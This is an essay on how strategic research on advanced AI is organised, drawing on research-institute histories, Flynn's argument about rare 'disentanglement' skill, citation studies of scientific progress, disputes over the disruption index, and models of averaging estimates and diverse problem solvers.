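# How strategic research on advanced AI is organised: individual thinkers, collaborations and crowds

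## What is strategic research on advanced AI, and in what ways can it be organised?

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. People in the field ask who should build very capable AI systems, under what rules and at what pace, and what governments and companies should prepare for. The field is young, and much of the work has come from a few nonprofits and university institutes, many of them in Oxford, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. There is no settled view of how to organise the research. Some would rely on a few unusually gifted thinkers, while others put more trust in research groups with outside reviewers, or in large numbers of people who each answer the same question.

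### What the field covers

Definitions of AI strategy vary in breadth. In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) treats strategy as research that informs interventions toward a particular goal, and AI strategy as the branch concerned with making AI go better. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who wrote partly to explain the founding of the research organisation Convergence, use the term more narrowly, for strategy research that aims to reduce existential risk from AI (a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Under the narrower definition, a study of how to share the wealth that AI creates would probably fall outside the field. The broader definition fits current practice better. For example, the *About us* page of Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, lists the sharing of abundance and the rights of digital minds among the challenges that AI will bring. AI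 strategy is also part of macrostrategy, which is research on the largest strategic questions about humanity's long-run future.

Rozendal and colleagues also distinguish strategy research from ethics, tactics research and implementation. Ethics provides a goal, strategy research looks for the best way to reach it, tactics research works out how to execute one part of the plan, and implementation is the execution. In their example, a strategist concludes that the world needs less competition around human-level AI, and a tactical researcher then studies how to build trust on AI between the American and Chinese governments. They concede that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics.

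Technical safety work, in which engineers and computer scientists try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, differs from strategic research, but strategists draw on it. Stein-Perlman describes one way they do so, threat modelling, in which a researcher traces how an AI system might cause serious harm to find points where somebody could intervene. Carrying out policy, which includes lobbying, drafting laws and running agencies, also differs from strategic research, though the same organisations often do some of both. Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition* gives the group two jobs, researching neglected topics and looking for people who will act on the results. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a larger research organisation now based in London, lent staff to a British ministry and to the OECD, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

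The field's questions vary widely in kind, and one of the vaguest is which kinds of AI transition are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or jump quickly from roughly present-day systems to ones that outperform people at nearly everything. A policy that helps in the first case could be useless or harmful in the second. Researchers cannot start by collecting data, because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) have no agreed meaning, and nobody has a complete list of the scenarios to compare.

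"How fast are AI task horizons growing?" is a much more bounded question. A task horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. To answer the question, a team times people on a set of tasks, runs successive AI models on the same tasks and fits a trend. Critics can object to the choice of tasks, but that is a dispute about measurement, and each new model provides more evidence.

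Other questions are about what to do, such as whether a state should build a national AI project. Stein-Perlman lists projects on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes among the things that states can do, but in the same essay he suggests that the slogan "we need a Manhattan Project for AI" might be harmful to spread. A good answer needs facts about cost, forecasts of how rivals would respond, and a judgement about who ought to control such a project. Researchers are also studying the international version of the question. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a January 2026 series that includes an article on what an international project to develop AGI should look like.

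### Framing questions and checking answers

Strategic questions often need framing before anyone can answer them. Framing means choosing the terms, splitting the problem into parts and deciding what would count as an answer. Rozendal and colleagues say that the problems in a new field are messy, entangled and vague, and that the first job is to give them some structure. This kind of work has been called disentanglement research since 2017. Stein-Perlman's essay is a sign of how unsettled the methods were in 2023. He lists ten ways to approach AI strategy without ranking them, including writing a plan for each important actor, imagining a future that went well and asking what made it so, and assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

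This matters for organisation because it is much easier to divide up the work of answering a question than the work of framing it. If two hundred people each give a probability for the same event, an organiser can take the median. But if they each write an essay on the plausible kinds of AI transition, someone has to read the essays and decide which distinctions are worth keeping.

Rozendal and colleagues model how the balance shifts. They expect the value of research at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, because the framing is hard and questions at the level above remain open. It speeds up as each good piece of work raises several new questions that others can take on, then slows again once researchers have either solved the big questions or found them intractable. If that is right, a field needs a few people early on who are good at framing, and can use many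 more contributors later. However, they support the model with argument but no data, and it gives researchers in a field no way to tell which part of the curve they have reached.

The other difficulty is that many answers cannot be checked for years. Luke Muehlhauser, who in 2012 ran the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, opened one post in his series *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* with Norman Rasmussen's analysis of nuclear power plants. The analysis correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed, and Muehlhauser argued that the accident might not have happened had the industry heeded it. The example supports his claim that strategic analysis can be valuable, but the clearest test of Rasmussen's analysis was the kind of event it could have helped to prevent. Advice about choices is even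 harder to test. If a state builds a national AI project, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not.

Rozendal and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this. They describe strategy research as self-correcting, since researchers can change their focus as they learn, and as less likely than action to do direct harm, since its advice is general and leaves time to catch mistakes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University from 2005 to 2024, offers some support for the claim about self-correction. It gave much of its early effort to the ethics of human enhancement. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its members (Sandberg, 2024), reports that by 2010 the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor beside global catastrophic risks and AI, and the institute moved on. But the members changed course on their own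 judgement, with no outside result to force them, and a group with worse judgement would have had nothing to correct it.

Some parts of strategic questions can be tested early. GovAI describes a study of biological risk in which researchers asked specialists and forecasters about the growing capabilities of language models. The models turned out to have already crossed some thresholds that the experts had expected them to reach only after 2030. So research organisers can sometimes check part of a question that can't be checked as a whole, though they learn only about that part.

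### The forms of organisation

The simplest arrangement is a single thinker who chooses the question, defines the terms and writes the answer. One person keeps the whole argument in mind, which helps when its parts depend on each other, and can proceed without anyone else's agreement. But that person's blind spots will affect the result unless a reader catches them. The usual example is *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI that far exceeds human ability, though it was not entirely solitary work. Sandberg recalls that a study group at FHI discussed the book while Bostrom was writing it, and that people at a conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript.

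In a small closed group, hired or invited colleagues argue with each other before they publish. Forethought's *Careers* describes weekly seminars in which staff work at a whiteboard on ideas that confuse them, or all comment on the same draft at once. Much of Forethought's work has several authors, some of it circulates only as private documents, and staff may publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with. Members of such a group can frame questions together because they share enough background to follow a half-formed idea. But they may also share the errors of that background, and they choose their own critics.

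In a reviewed report, one author or a small team stays in charge but asks named or selected outsiders to test the result. The reviewers may write criticisms, give their own estimates of the key quantities, or both. GovAI cites a December 2025 report by its researcher Luca Righetti on how AI might change the risk of bioterrorism. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people whose forecasts in earlier contests were unusually accurate) reviewed it. Their median estimates were similar to his, though every forecast was highly uncertain. Such agreement gives some reassurance about the numbers, but it is weaker evidence for the framing, since the reviewers started from a model the author had already built.

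An expert panel asks several specialists the same questions and combines or compares their answers. The organiser may take a median, report the spread, or let the panellists see each other's reasons and answer again. In 2025 GovAI worked with the OECD on a survey of experts about thresholds for advanced AI systems, the levels of capability or risk at which special precautions would apply. The experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set these thresholds. A panel can establish what specialists think and where they disagree, but the specialists may still be wrong, particularly on subjects where none of them has had much feedback.

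Someone who publishes an open problem list frames the questions and leaves them for anyone who wants to answer them. The list is meant for people outside the group that wrote it, such as students looking for a thesis topic or academics in neighbouring fields. AI strategy researchers published lists of this kind in 2012 and 2014. A list takes little effort to publish, but it may lead to no research because readers have no obligation to work on it.

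In a prize competition, a sponsor states a question, sets a deadline, invites entries from anyone and pays for the best ones after seeing them, whereas an employer commits to a salary before knowing what the work will produce. A prize can reach people whom the sponsor would never have thought to hire. However, it needs judges who can recognise a good answer, and most entrants are not paid for their work, which may put off people with other demands on their time.

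In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for stated events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Entrants need no credentials, the organisers can combine their answers into a single figure, and over time the scores build up a record of who forecasts well. Each question must be resolved, meaning settled by a known outcome, so the organisers must ask about events that will clearly either happen or not by a given date. This makes a tournament far more open in who can answer the questions than in who can choose them. The same is true of panels and prizes, where hundreds of people may take part but a handful of organisers usually decide what to ask.

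### A short institutional history

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, with initial funding through the Oxford school endowed by the author and entrepreneur James Martin. For the first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg, who warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, writes that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills, because academic funders prefer research that has a track record and fits clearly within a discipline. The institute tended to take up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible and pass it on to others as it matured. AI became the main example of this. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*.

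In 2012, Muehlhauser's series of posts *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* set out concrete proposals that donors could fund at the Singularity Institute, each with an estimated cost. Strategic research was one of them. *Superintelligence* then made the case for such research to a far larger audience. In a passage that Rozendal and colleagues quote, Bostrom argued that strategic analysis has especially high expected value when people are unsure even whether some of the most important factors help or harm.

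According to its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes the statement's phrase for the cause, "increasing administrative headwinds". In the statement, FHI also credits itself with inspiring a whole ecosystem of organisations, and the later groups partly support this claim.

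Of FHI's successors, Forethought works in the most similar style, and its own staff make the comparison. The group started in mid-2024, and its launch announcement, *Forethought*, describes it as an AI macrostrategy research group funded by two wealthy donors. By autumn 2026 it listed fourteen people, nine of them in research posts. It still studies some of the oldest questions. On 5 October 2026 it posted a new analysis of how fast and how large a "software intelligence explosion" would be, meaning a burst of progress in which AI systems improve AI software.

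The larger organisations mostly work closer to decisions. GovAI had 40 full-time staff, including visitors, at the end of 2025, up from around 30 a year earlier, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. Its topics in 2025 included the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the share of companies' tasks that language models could affect. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which combines legal research with advice to governments, grew from 20 to 28 people over the same year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, study the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring. Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists a head of data and trends and several software engineers, a staff suited to measurable questions such as the growth of task horizons.

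GovAI, LawAI and Forethought together have roughly eighty people, including managers and operations staff, and far more people want to join them. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025 and took about eighty fellows. An application is weak evidence that someone could do strategic research well, but salaried posts and fellowships can use only a tiny part of the effort people are offering.

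## Why might a few exceptional thinkers matter most?

Research groups in AI strategy turn away most of the people who want to join them. The groups may lack the money and managers to take more, or the field's most important work may need a skill that few people have. If the skill is scarce, hiring many more people would not speed up that work much. Carrick Flynn gave both explanations in September 2017 and put more weight on the scarce skill. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he was writing in a personal capacity.

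### Flynn's argument

To choose a good strategy, researchers need to know, for example, whether one actor or several will control the most advanced systems, how arms races start and how openly developers should publish their work. Flynn thought these questions were so entangled and poorly defined that the methods of existing disciplines mostly did not fit them. He called the work of framing them "disentanglement research".

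Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, who both read his draft, suggested what that work might produce. Leung proposed a model of one part of AI strategy, showing its components and how they connect, or a future scenario broken down into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every case. Garfinkel proposed a taxonomy of the plausible kinds of AI transition, so that researchers could say which policies would help in each.

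Flynn then argued that the skill is rare and hard to spot. He had tried such work and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle with it. He compared it to an aptitude for mathematics or languages, which people with other talents or expertise do not necessarily have. He thought good work was fairly easy to recognise once finished, and named Bostrom as the outstanding example. This makes recruiting difficult, because past work is the only good sign that someone has the skill.

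On this view, even a little progress could be very valuable, because each clarified question would give dozens or hundreds of other researchers something to work on. Until then, most people, including extremely talented ones, would struggle to contribute directly. Flynn advised them to build skills and move into influential positions, especially in government, so they could act quickly once a direction emerged. He made exceptions for operations staff and for specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics, international relations, law and forecasting.

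Most concrete policy would have to wait as well. Flynn thought only three or four recommendations looked sound despite the uncertainty: fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, fund joint intergovernmental research projects in neutral countries. He did not know whether governments should set up national AI labs or make developers strictly liable for accidents. It is hard to pass the opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, so acting on a guess could close off better options.

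The evidence for all this is one recruiter's experience. Flynn could only observe people who had both the interest and the free time to attempt such work, so he may have missed others who would have been good at it. Good disentanglement may also be harder to recognise than Flynn claims. A reader can tell quickly whether an essay makes a confusing subject feel clearer, but it may take years to learn whether the essay divided the subject correctly.

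### Objections, and what happened next

Some of Flynn's reviewers questioned whether disentanglement was as central as he claimed. He thought the main disagreement was about how many concrete, well-defined questions remained unanswered and how much the answers would clarify the strategic picture. If there were many such questions, many more people could be useful right away. One reviewer also thought his examples of important questions were a poor sample.

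In the comments under the post, a reader with experience of the medical establishment objected to the method, arguing that AI strategy depends on the behaviour of complex organisations such as governments, companies and academic communities. The reader guessed that ten clever outsiders who tried to list every hypothesis about the medical establishment would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an insider could refute in minutes. The reader thought that experience was scarce and that people should start working with the relevant institutions now, on less important issues if necessary.

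This objection is a thought experiment, but it limits the scope of Flynn's argument. Nobody has experience of a world in which AI outperforms people at nearly everything, so some conceptual work about that world is unavoidable. But somebody who has worked in a ministry probably knows more than a gifted philosopher about how one would respond to an alarming test result.

Another reader, who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington, criticised the advice to wait. Some questions might never get a confident answer, and meanwhile other groups would make their own recommendations, gain influence and frame the debate, perhaps in terms of military advantage instead of safety. So early choices can lock in bad outcomes even if the strategists stay silent. The reader also pointed out that a published proposal invites criticism and further work from others, and that people can learn from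 small, reversible mistakes made early. The risk of lock-in, which Flynn had treated as a reason for delay, is therefore also a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on whether someone else will act in the meantime.

Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", without a reason. The shortage of institutions has certainly eased. In 2017 FHI alone needed to fill four operations roles within a few months, and Flynn reported similar shortages elsewhere. GovAI and LawAI now each employ dozens of people. Both also advise governments, so they did not wait for strategic clarity before doing policy work.

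The framing problem has been harder to solve. Flynn tentatively recommended joint intergovernmental projects, and Forethought's 2026 work on an international AGI project covers a similar subject. Garfinkel's taxonomy depended partly on whether an intelligence explosion would produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and Forethought was still publishing new analysis of that in October 2026. So some of the central questions of 2017 are still open, even though the field has grown a lot. Flynn's argument would explain this if the field had added few people with the rare skill, but the questions could also be too hard for anyone.

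### Do a few people produce most of the progress in science?

An older version of this dispute concerns science in general. According to the Newton hypothesis, a few outstanding scientists produce most of the progress, and they build mainly on each other's work. It is named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. The Ortega hypothesis is the opposite view, that great discoveries rest on a mass of modest contributions. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who credited much of the progress of experimental science to "fabulously mediocre" men.

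Cole and Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, tested the two views by looking at whose work physicists cite. They took the most-cited paper of each of 84 physicists and traced its references. About 60% of the cited work came from nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists. Even fairly minor papers drew disproportionately on eminent scientists. The Coles concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work that later discoveries rest on, and tentatively suggested that training fewer scientists need not slow progress.

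*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) reports a far larger test, covering about 868,000 papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the nearly ten million references in them. Bornmann and his colleagues ranked both the citing and the cited papers by how often each had been cited. If Newton was right, the most-cited papers should draw on earlier top papers more than middling papers do. If Ortega was right, both groups should draw equally on work of medium impact.

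The results favoured Newton in all four fields. Authors might cite famous papers out of laziness, so Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how famous they would become. The pattern barely changed. But a notable share of the references in top papers still went to work of medium impact, and we can't tell from the data whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

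The pattern was also much weaker in the social sciences, which are probably closer to AI strategy than biology is. The top 1% of papers received more than 20% of all references in the life and health sciences but less than 10% in the social sciences. Part of the gap may come from poor coverage, since the database contained only 3% of the works that social scientists cited. It may also arise because social scientists belong to separate schools of thought that seldom build on each other. AI strategy researchers do not share an established set of methods either, so they may be divided in the same way.

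Critics have also questioned whether citations measure influence at all. MacRoberts and MacRoberts argued in the 1980s that reference lists leave out much of what scientists actually use, so the results of the Ortega studies were artefacts. Hoerman and Nowicke later traced, in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (1995), how errors about particular works spread from one paper on the Ortega hypothesis to the next, which suggests that some authors cited works they had not looked at.

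Even if citations are a fair measure, the large study counts influential papers, and many papers have several authors. It also describes influence only after the fact. It is quite possible that a few people do most of the important work but that nobody can tell beforehand who they will be.

### Do small teams have more original ideas?

Researchers have also studied whether individuals and small teams produce a different kind of work from large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. People who favour small groups can cite the finding in the title, but researchers have since challenged the study's measure of disruption.

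The measure is called the disruption index. For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and it runs from −1 to +1. With F = 10, B = 5 and R = 5, for example, D is 0.25. A high score means that later authors cite the paper without going back to its sources, as if it had replaced them. A negative score means that they mostly cite it together with its sources, which suggests that it developed an existing idea.

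The 2017 preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports results from an earlier data set of more than 50 million items. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Solo authors and small teams also built on older, less popular work.

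Lone authors may choose different topics from large teams. To check whether this explained the effect, Wu and colleagues compared papers the same scientist had written in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for content. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the effect comes largely from large teams' longer reference lists. If a paper has fifty references instead of five, someone who cites it is more likely to cite one of its references too, which moves that citation from F to B. A longer list also increases R, which pulls the score towards zero. Using about 47 million publications, they randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

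Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. On this index the mean rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, though they do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. They tested how often each index ranks an expert-recognised breakthrough above an ordinary paper, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across six sets of recognised papers, the new index did so 94% to 98% of the time and the old one 26% to 79%.

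Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), a group that includes the original study's first author, Lingfei Wu, replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They pointed out that a paper can only score negatively against a reference with more than half as many citations as the paper itself. A famous paper therefore scores positively against all its obscure references, and these scores can dominate the average.

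Their example is a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate (a state of very cold matter) in sodium, soon after another group had done so in rubidium. The experiment won a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery. The old index gives it −0.55 and the new one +0.61. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. Because the new index hardly ever classes a major paper as development, it is a poor guide to whether researchers develop or disrupt earlier work.

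The reply is less successful in defending the original finding. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work, the bottom 5% on the old index. This supports the 2019 paper's claim that large teams develop existing ideas. It does not show that small teams are more likely to produce strongly disruptive work when reference lists are equal, which is the claim that matters for the case for individual thinkers. Huang and Xie also cite a 2025 study by Petersen and colleagues, in which the link between larger teams and lower disruption largely disappeared after adjustment for reference and citation counts. For now, the claim that small teams are more original is too contested to rely on much in decisions about AI strategy.

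### Choosing people before they have done the work

If a few people matter far more than the rest, as Flynn argues, but only their past work reveals who they are, organisations have a practical problem finding new ones. How they should search depends on how unequal people's ability is.

Suppose that ability, measured by the value of the work a person would produce, follows a Pareto distribution. The share of people with ability above x is then (m/x)^a, where m is the lowest ability in the pool and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail, with more extreme outliers. In a pool of n people, about n(m/x)^a will have ability above x. The best person's ability is roughly the value of x at which this number equals one, so x ≈ m·n^(1/a).

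The table applies this formula to GovAI's fellowships, which had 18,000 applications for about eighty places in 2025. It gives the approximate ability of the best person in each pool as a multiple of the lowest ability.

| People in the pool | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 18,000 | 687 | 134 | 26 |

If the exponent were 2 and GovAI had chosen its fellows by lottery, the best fellow would have been about a fifteenth as able as the best applicant. This is only an illustration, because GovAI does not use a lottery and the true exponent is unknown. Height, by contrast, has a thin tail. If men average 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 80 will be about 192 cm and the tallest of 18,000 about 203 cm, only 6% taller.

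Some evidence suggests that scientific output has a heavy tail. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors who publish k papers falls roughly as 1/k², which corresponds to a Pareto exponent a of about 1. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found a log-normal distribution at two large American laboratories. A log-normal distribution is also very unequal, but the output of the most productive of n people grows more slowly with n than under any Pareto distribution. However, both findings are about numbers of papers, which depend on jobs, equipment and luck as well as ability, and a strategist could publish a great deal without clarifying anything.

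Given the heavy tail, an organisation that can identify the best people from their CVs should hire them and ignore nearly everyone else. Otherwise, it has to let many people try. Flynn's own premises favour letting many people try, because someone who has never had the chance to attempt such work cannot have a record of success at it. This wide search makes sense even if only the single best result counts. Averaging many people's answers is a separate reason for involving large numbers.

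Suppose that only the best person's work has any value, that each trial reveals ability perfectly, and that the least able person's work would be worth twenty times the cost of a trial. The organiser should keep testing people until the expected improvement in the best result no longer covers the cost of another trial. That means testing about 17 people if a = 3, 100 if a = 2, and about 2,400 if a = 1.5. So if exceptional people cannot be identified in advance, the organiser should test more people in fields that depend more on them.

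The experience of physics suggests that exceptional thinkers are hard to pick out. One of the Coles returned to the question in 1985 with a colleague named Meyer. American physics departments had varied the number of assistant professors they hired considerably between 1963 and 1975. If the departments could reliably identify the best candidates, the proportion of good scientists should have fallen when they hired more, but it stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance does depend on the number of people who enter the field, contrary to the tentative suggestion of 1972. Of the assistant professors hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over the next 11 years, even though they had doctorates and had passed a selection process.

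James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 team study, drew a similar lesson for funders. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he recommends acting like a venture capitalist, who backs many small, largely disconnected efforts and expects most to fail. This advice requires only that results differ greatly in value and that these differences are hard to predict, so it does not depend on the disputed index.

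Designing the trial is the hard part for disentanglement research. One reader of Flynn's post proposed a test in which anyone could write a page or two on an under-defined question and receive a grade. The reader expected that graders could recognise most entries as weak within a paragraph or two, so judging would take little effort. That may be right for the weakest entries, but a good framing can take months to develop, and a short essay may favour fluent writers over good thinkers. The graders would also have to be good at disentanglement, or at least at recognising it, and would probably favour work like their own.

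Longer trials also have problems. In the 2017 preprint, Wu and colleagues studied papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, and found that funded small teams were no more disruptive than funded large ones. They suggested that reviewers might be conservative, that applicants might write cautious proposals to please them, or that teams might feel bound to a plan once someone had paid for it. The result depends on the disputed index, but the last explanation is a particular worry for disentanglement research, where a researcher may discover halfway through that the original question was wrong. A funder who wants to find people with this skill would have to let them change the question.

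## When do many contributors do better than the best individual?

An organiser who asks many people to contribute can use only the best person's work or combine what everyone produces, for example by averaging their estimates, letting them improve each other's answers or spreading them across different approaches. Mathematicians, philosophers and social scientists have worked out fairly precisely when each method of combining beats relying on the best individual, at least in simple models. It is much less clear which of these models resembles AI strategy.

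### Averaging estimates

Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and they answer 4, 8, 15 and 17. Their squared errors are 36, 4, 25 and 49, which average 28.5. The mean of their answers is 11, so the group's answer has a squared error of 1. The difference of 27.5 equals the variance of the four answers, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

The same relationship holds for any set of estimates:

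squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

To see why, we can split each person's error into the difference between their estimate and the group mean and the difference between the mean and the truth. If we square the sum and average it over the group, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the mean add up to zero. That leaves the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It also holds for many measures of error other than squared error, according to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023).

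The mean beats the average individual whenever people disagree, but it need not beat the best one. In the example it does, because the group's squared error is 1 and the closest individual answer, 8, has a squared error of 4. If the truth had been 7, the same four answers would have given the group a squared error of 16 and the person who said 8 an error of 1. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues against the idea that the identity gives thinkers a reason to defer to the majority. Someone with good evidence that they are far better than average can accept the arithmetic and keep their own estimate. The mean is most useful when nobody can tell in advance who the best judge will be.

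More disagreement does not always help either. If a fifth person joins the group and answers 30, the variance rises from 27.5 to about 80, but the average squared error of the individuals rises more, from 28.5 to about 103, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 23. More disagreement makes the mean more accurate only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the individuals' average squared error.

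Averaging also requires answers on a common scale, so the identity applies only to the parts of a strategic question that someone has already expressed as quantities, such as probabilities or dates. Forecasting tournaments measure how much averaging helps with quantitative questions in practice.

### Errors that people share

People who make the same mistake do not cancel each other out. Page's slides give the expected squared error of a group of n people as

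B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

where B is the average bias, Var is the average variance of the individual errors and Cov is the average covariance between two people's errors. As the group grows, only the middle term disappears.

Suppose everyone is unbiased and equally accurate, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The covariance is then r × Var, and the expected squared error is Var × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would be needed to do as well. The table gives values of this number.

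| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are about as informative as two independent ones, and adding more judges would not improve on that. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) finds more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

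An organiser can sometimes improve a panel's average more by adding a less accurate member whose errors are independent of the panel's than by adding another member like the existing ones. For example, if ten members each have an expected squared error of 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error of their mean is 0.55. An eleventh member of the same kind lowers it to 0.545, and no number of such members could bring it below 0.5. Adding instead one outsider whose expected squared error is 3, but whose errors are independent of the panel's, lowers it to 0.48 when everyone has the same weight.

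Nobody knows the correlation for AI strategists, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Many of them learned the subject from the same few works, especially *Superintelligence*, and groups such as Forethought rely on very few donors. Researchers who depend on the same funders may avoid the same unpopular conclusions. Those who live in the same few cities also hear the same arguments.

Contributors may agree because they share a mistake or because they are all judging good evidence well. An organiser can distinguish these only by checking whether contributors make the same errors on questions with known outcomes. In the biological-risk study described by GovAI, the experts expected some advances in language models to come years later than they did, which hints at a shared error. Averaging more forecasts from people with the same expectation would not have corrected it.

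### Problem solvers who build on each other's answers

The best-known argument that a varied group can beat a group of experts comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, people take turns improving their answers rather than averaging them. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean different ways of representing and attacking a problem, not differences of race, gender or age.

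Their main evidence was a simulation in which 2,000 possible answers form a circle, each with a random value from 1 to 100. A problem solver is a list of three step sizes, such as 4, 12 and 5. From its starting point, this solver checks the answer 4 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 12 places and 5 places, and repeats the cycle until no step leads to a better answer. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and the group stops when no member can improve the answer.

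Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with step sizes from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. They compared the nine best solvers with nine random ones on each of 1,000 random landscapes. The random group reached an average value of 94.82, against 92.53 for the best solvers, and did better on 97.6% of the landscapes. The best solvers did worse because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, and between them they used only five of the twelve step sizes, so the group was stuck when none of those steps led to a higher value.

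Hong and Page also proved a theorem under strict assumptions. It assumes that everyone values the answers the same way, that nobody ever makes an answer worse, that each solver sometimes falls short of the best answer, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in rising order of value. One solver can move from a to b and from c to d. Another, weaker on average, can only move from b to c. Starting from a, the stronger solver alone stops at b, but the two together reach d.

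In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. They had not ruled out ties. If two answers have the same value, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back, so the group keeps switching between them.

Thompson calls the theorem trivial because of what it compares. Hong and Page draw both the random group and the group of best performers from an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, while the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the best one. Copies add nothing in the model, so the theorem compares everybody working together with one person who, by assumption, cannot always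 solve the problem alone. Romaniega makes the same point by imagining a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao. Under Hong and Page's assumptions, the hundred would do no better than one, although real colleagues would divide up the work.

Thompson argued that Hong and Page's simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. She built groups with the highest possible score on their own measure of diversity, and these groups did worse than a typical random group. Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the validity of Hong and Page's theorem, but found her discussion of randomness valuable.

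Grim and colleagues point out that on Hong and Page's measure of variety, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. When they instead chose groups to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. So variety does explain the simulation's result, if it means having more step sizes to try.

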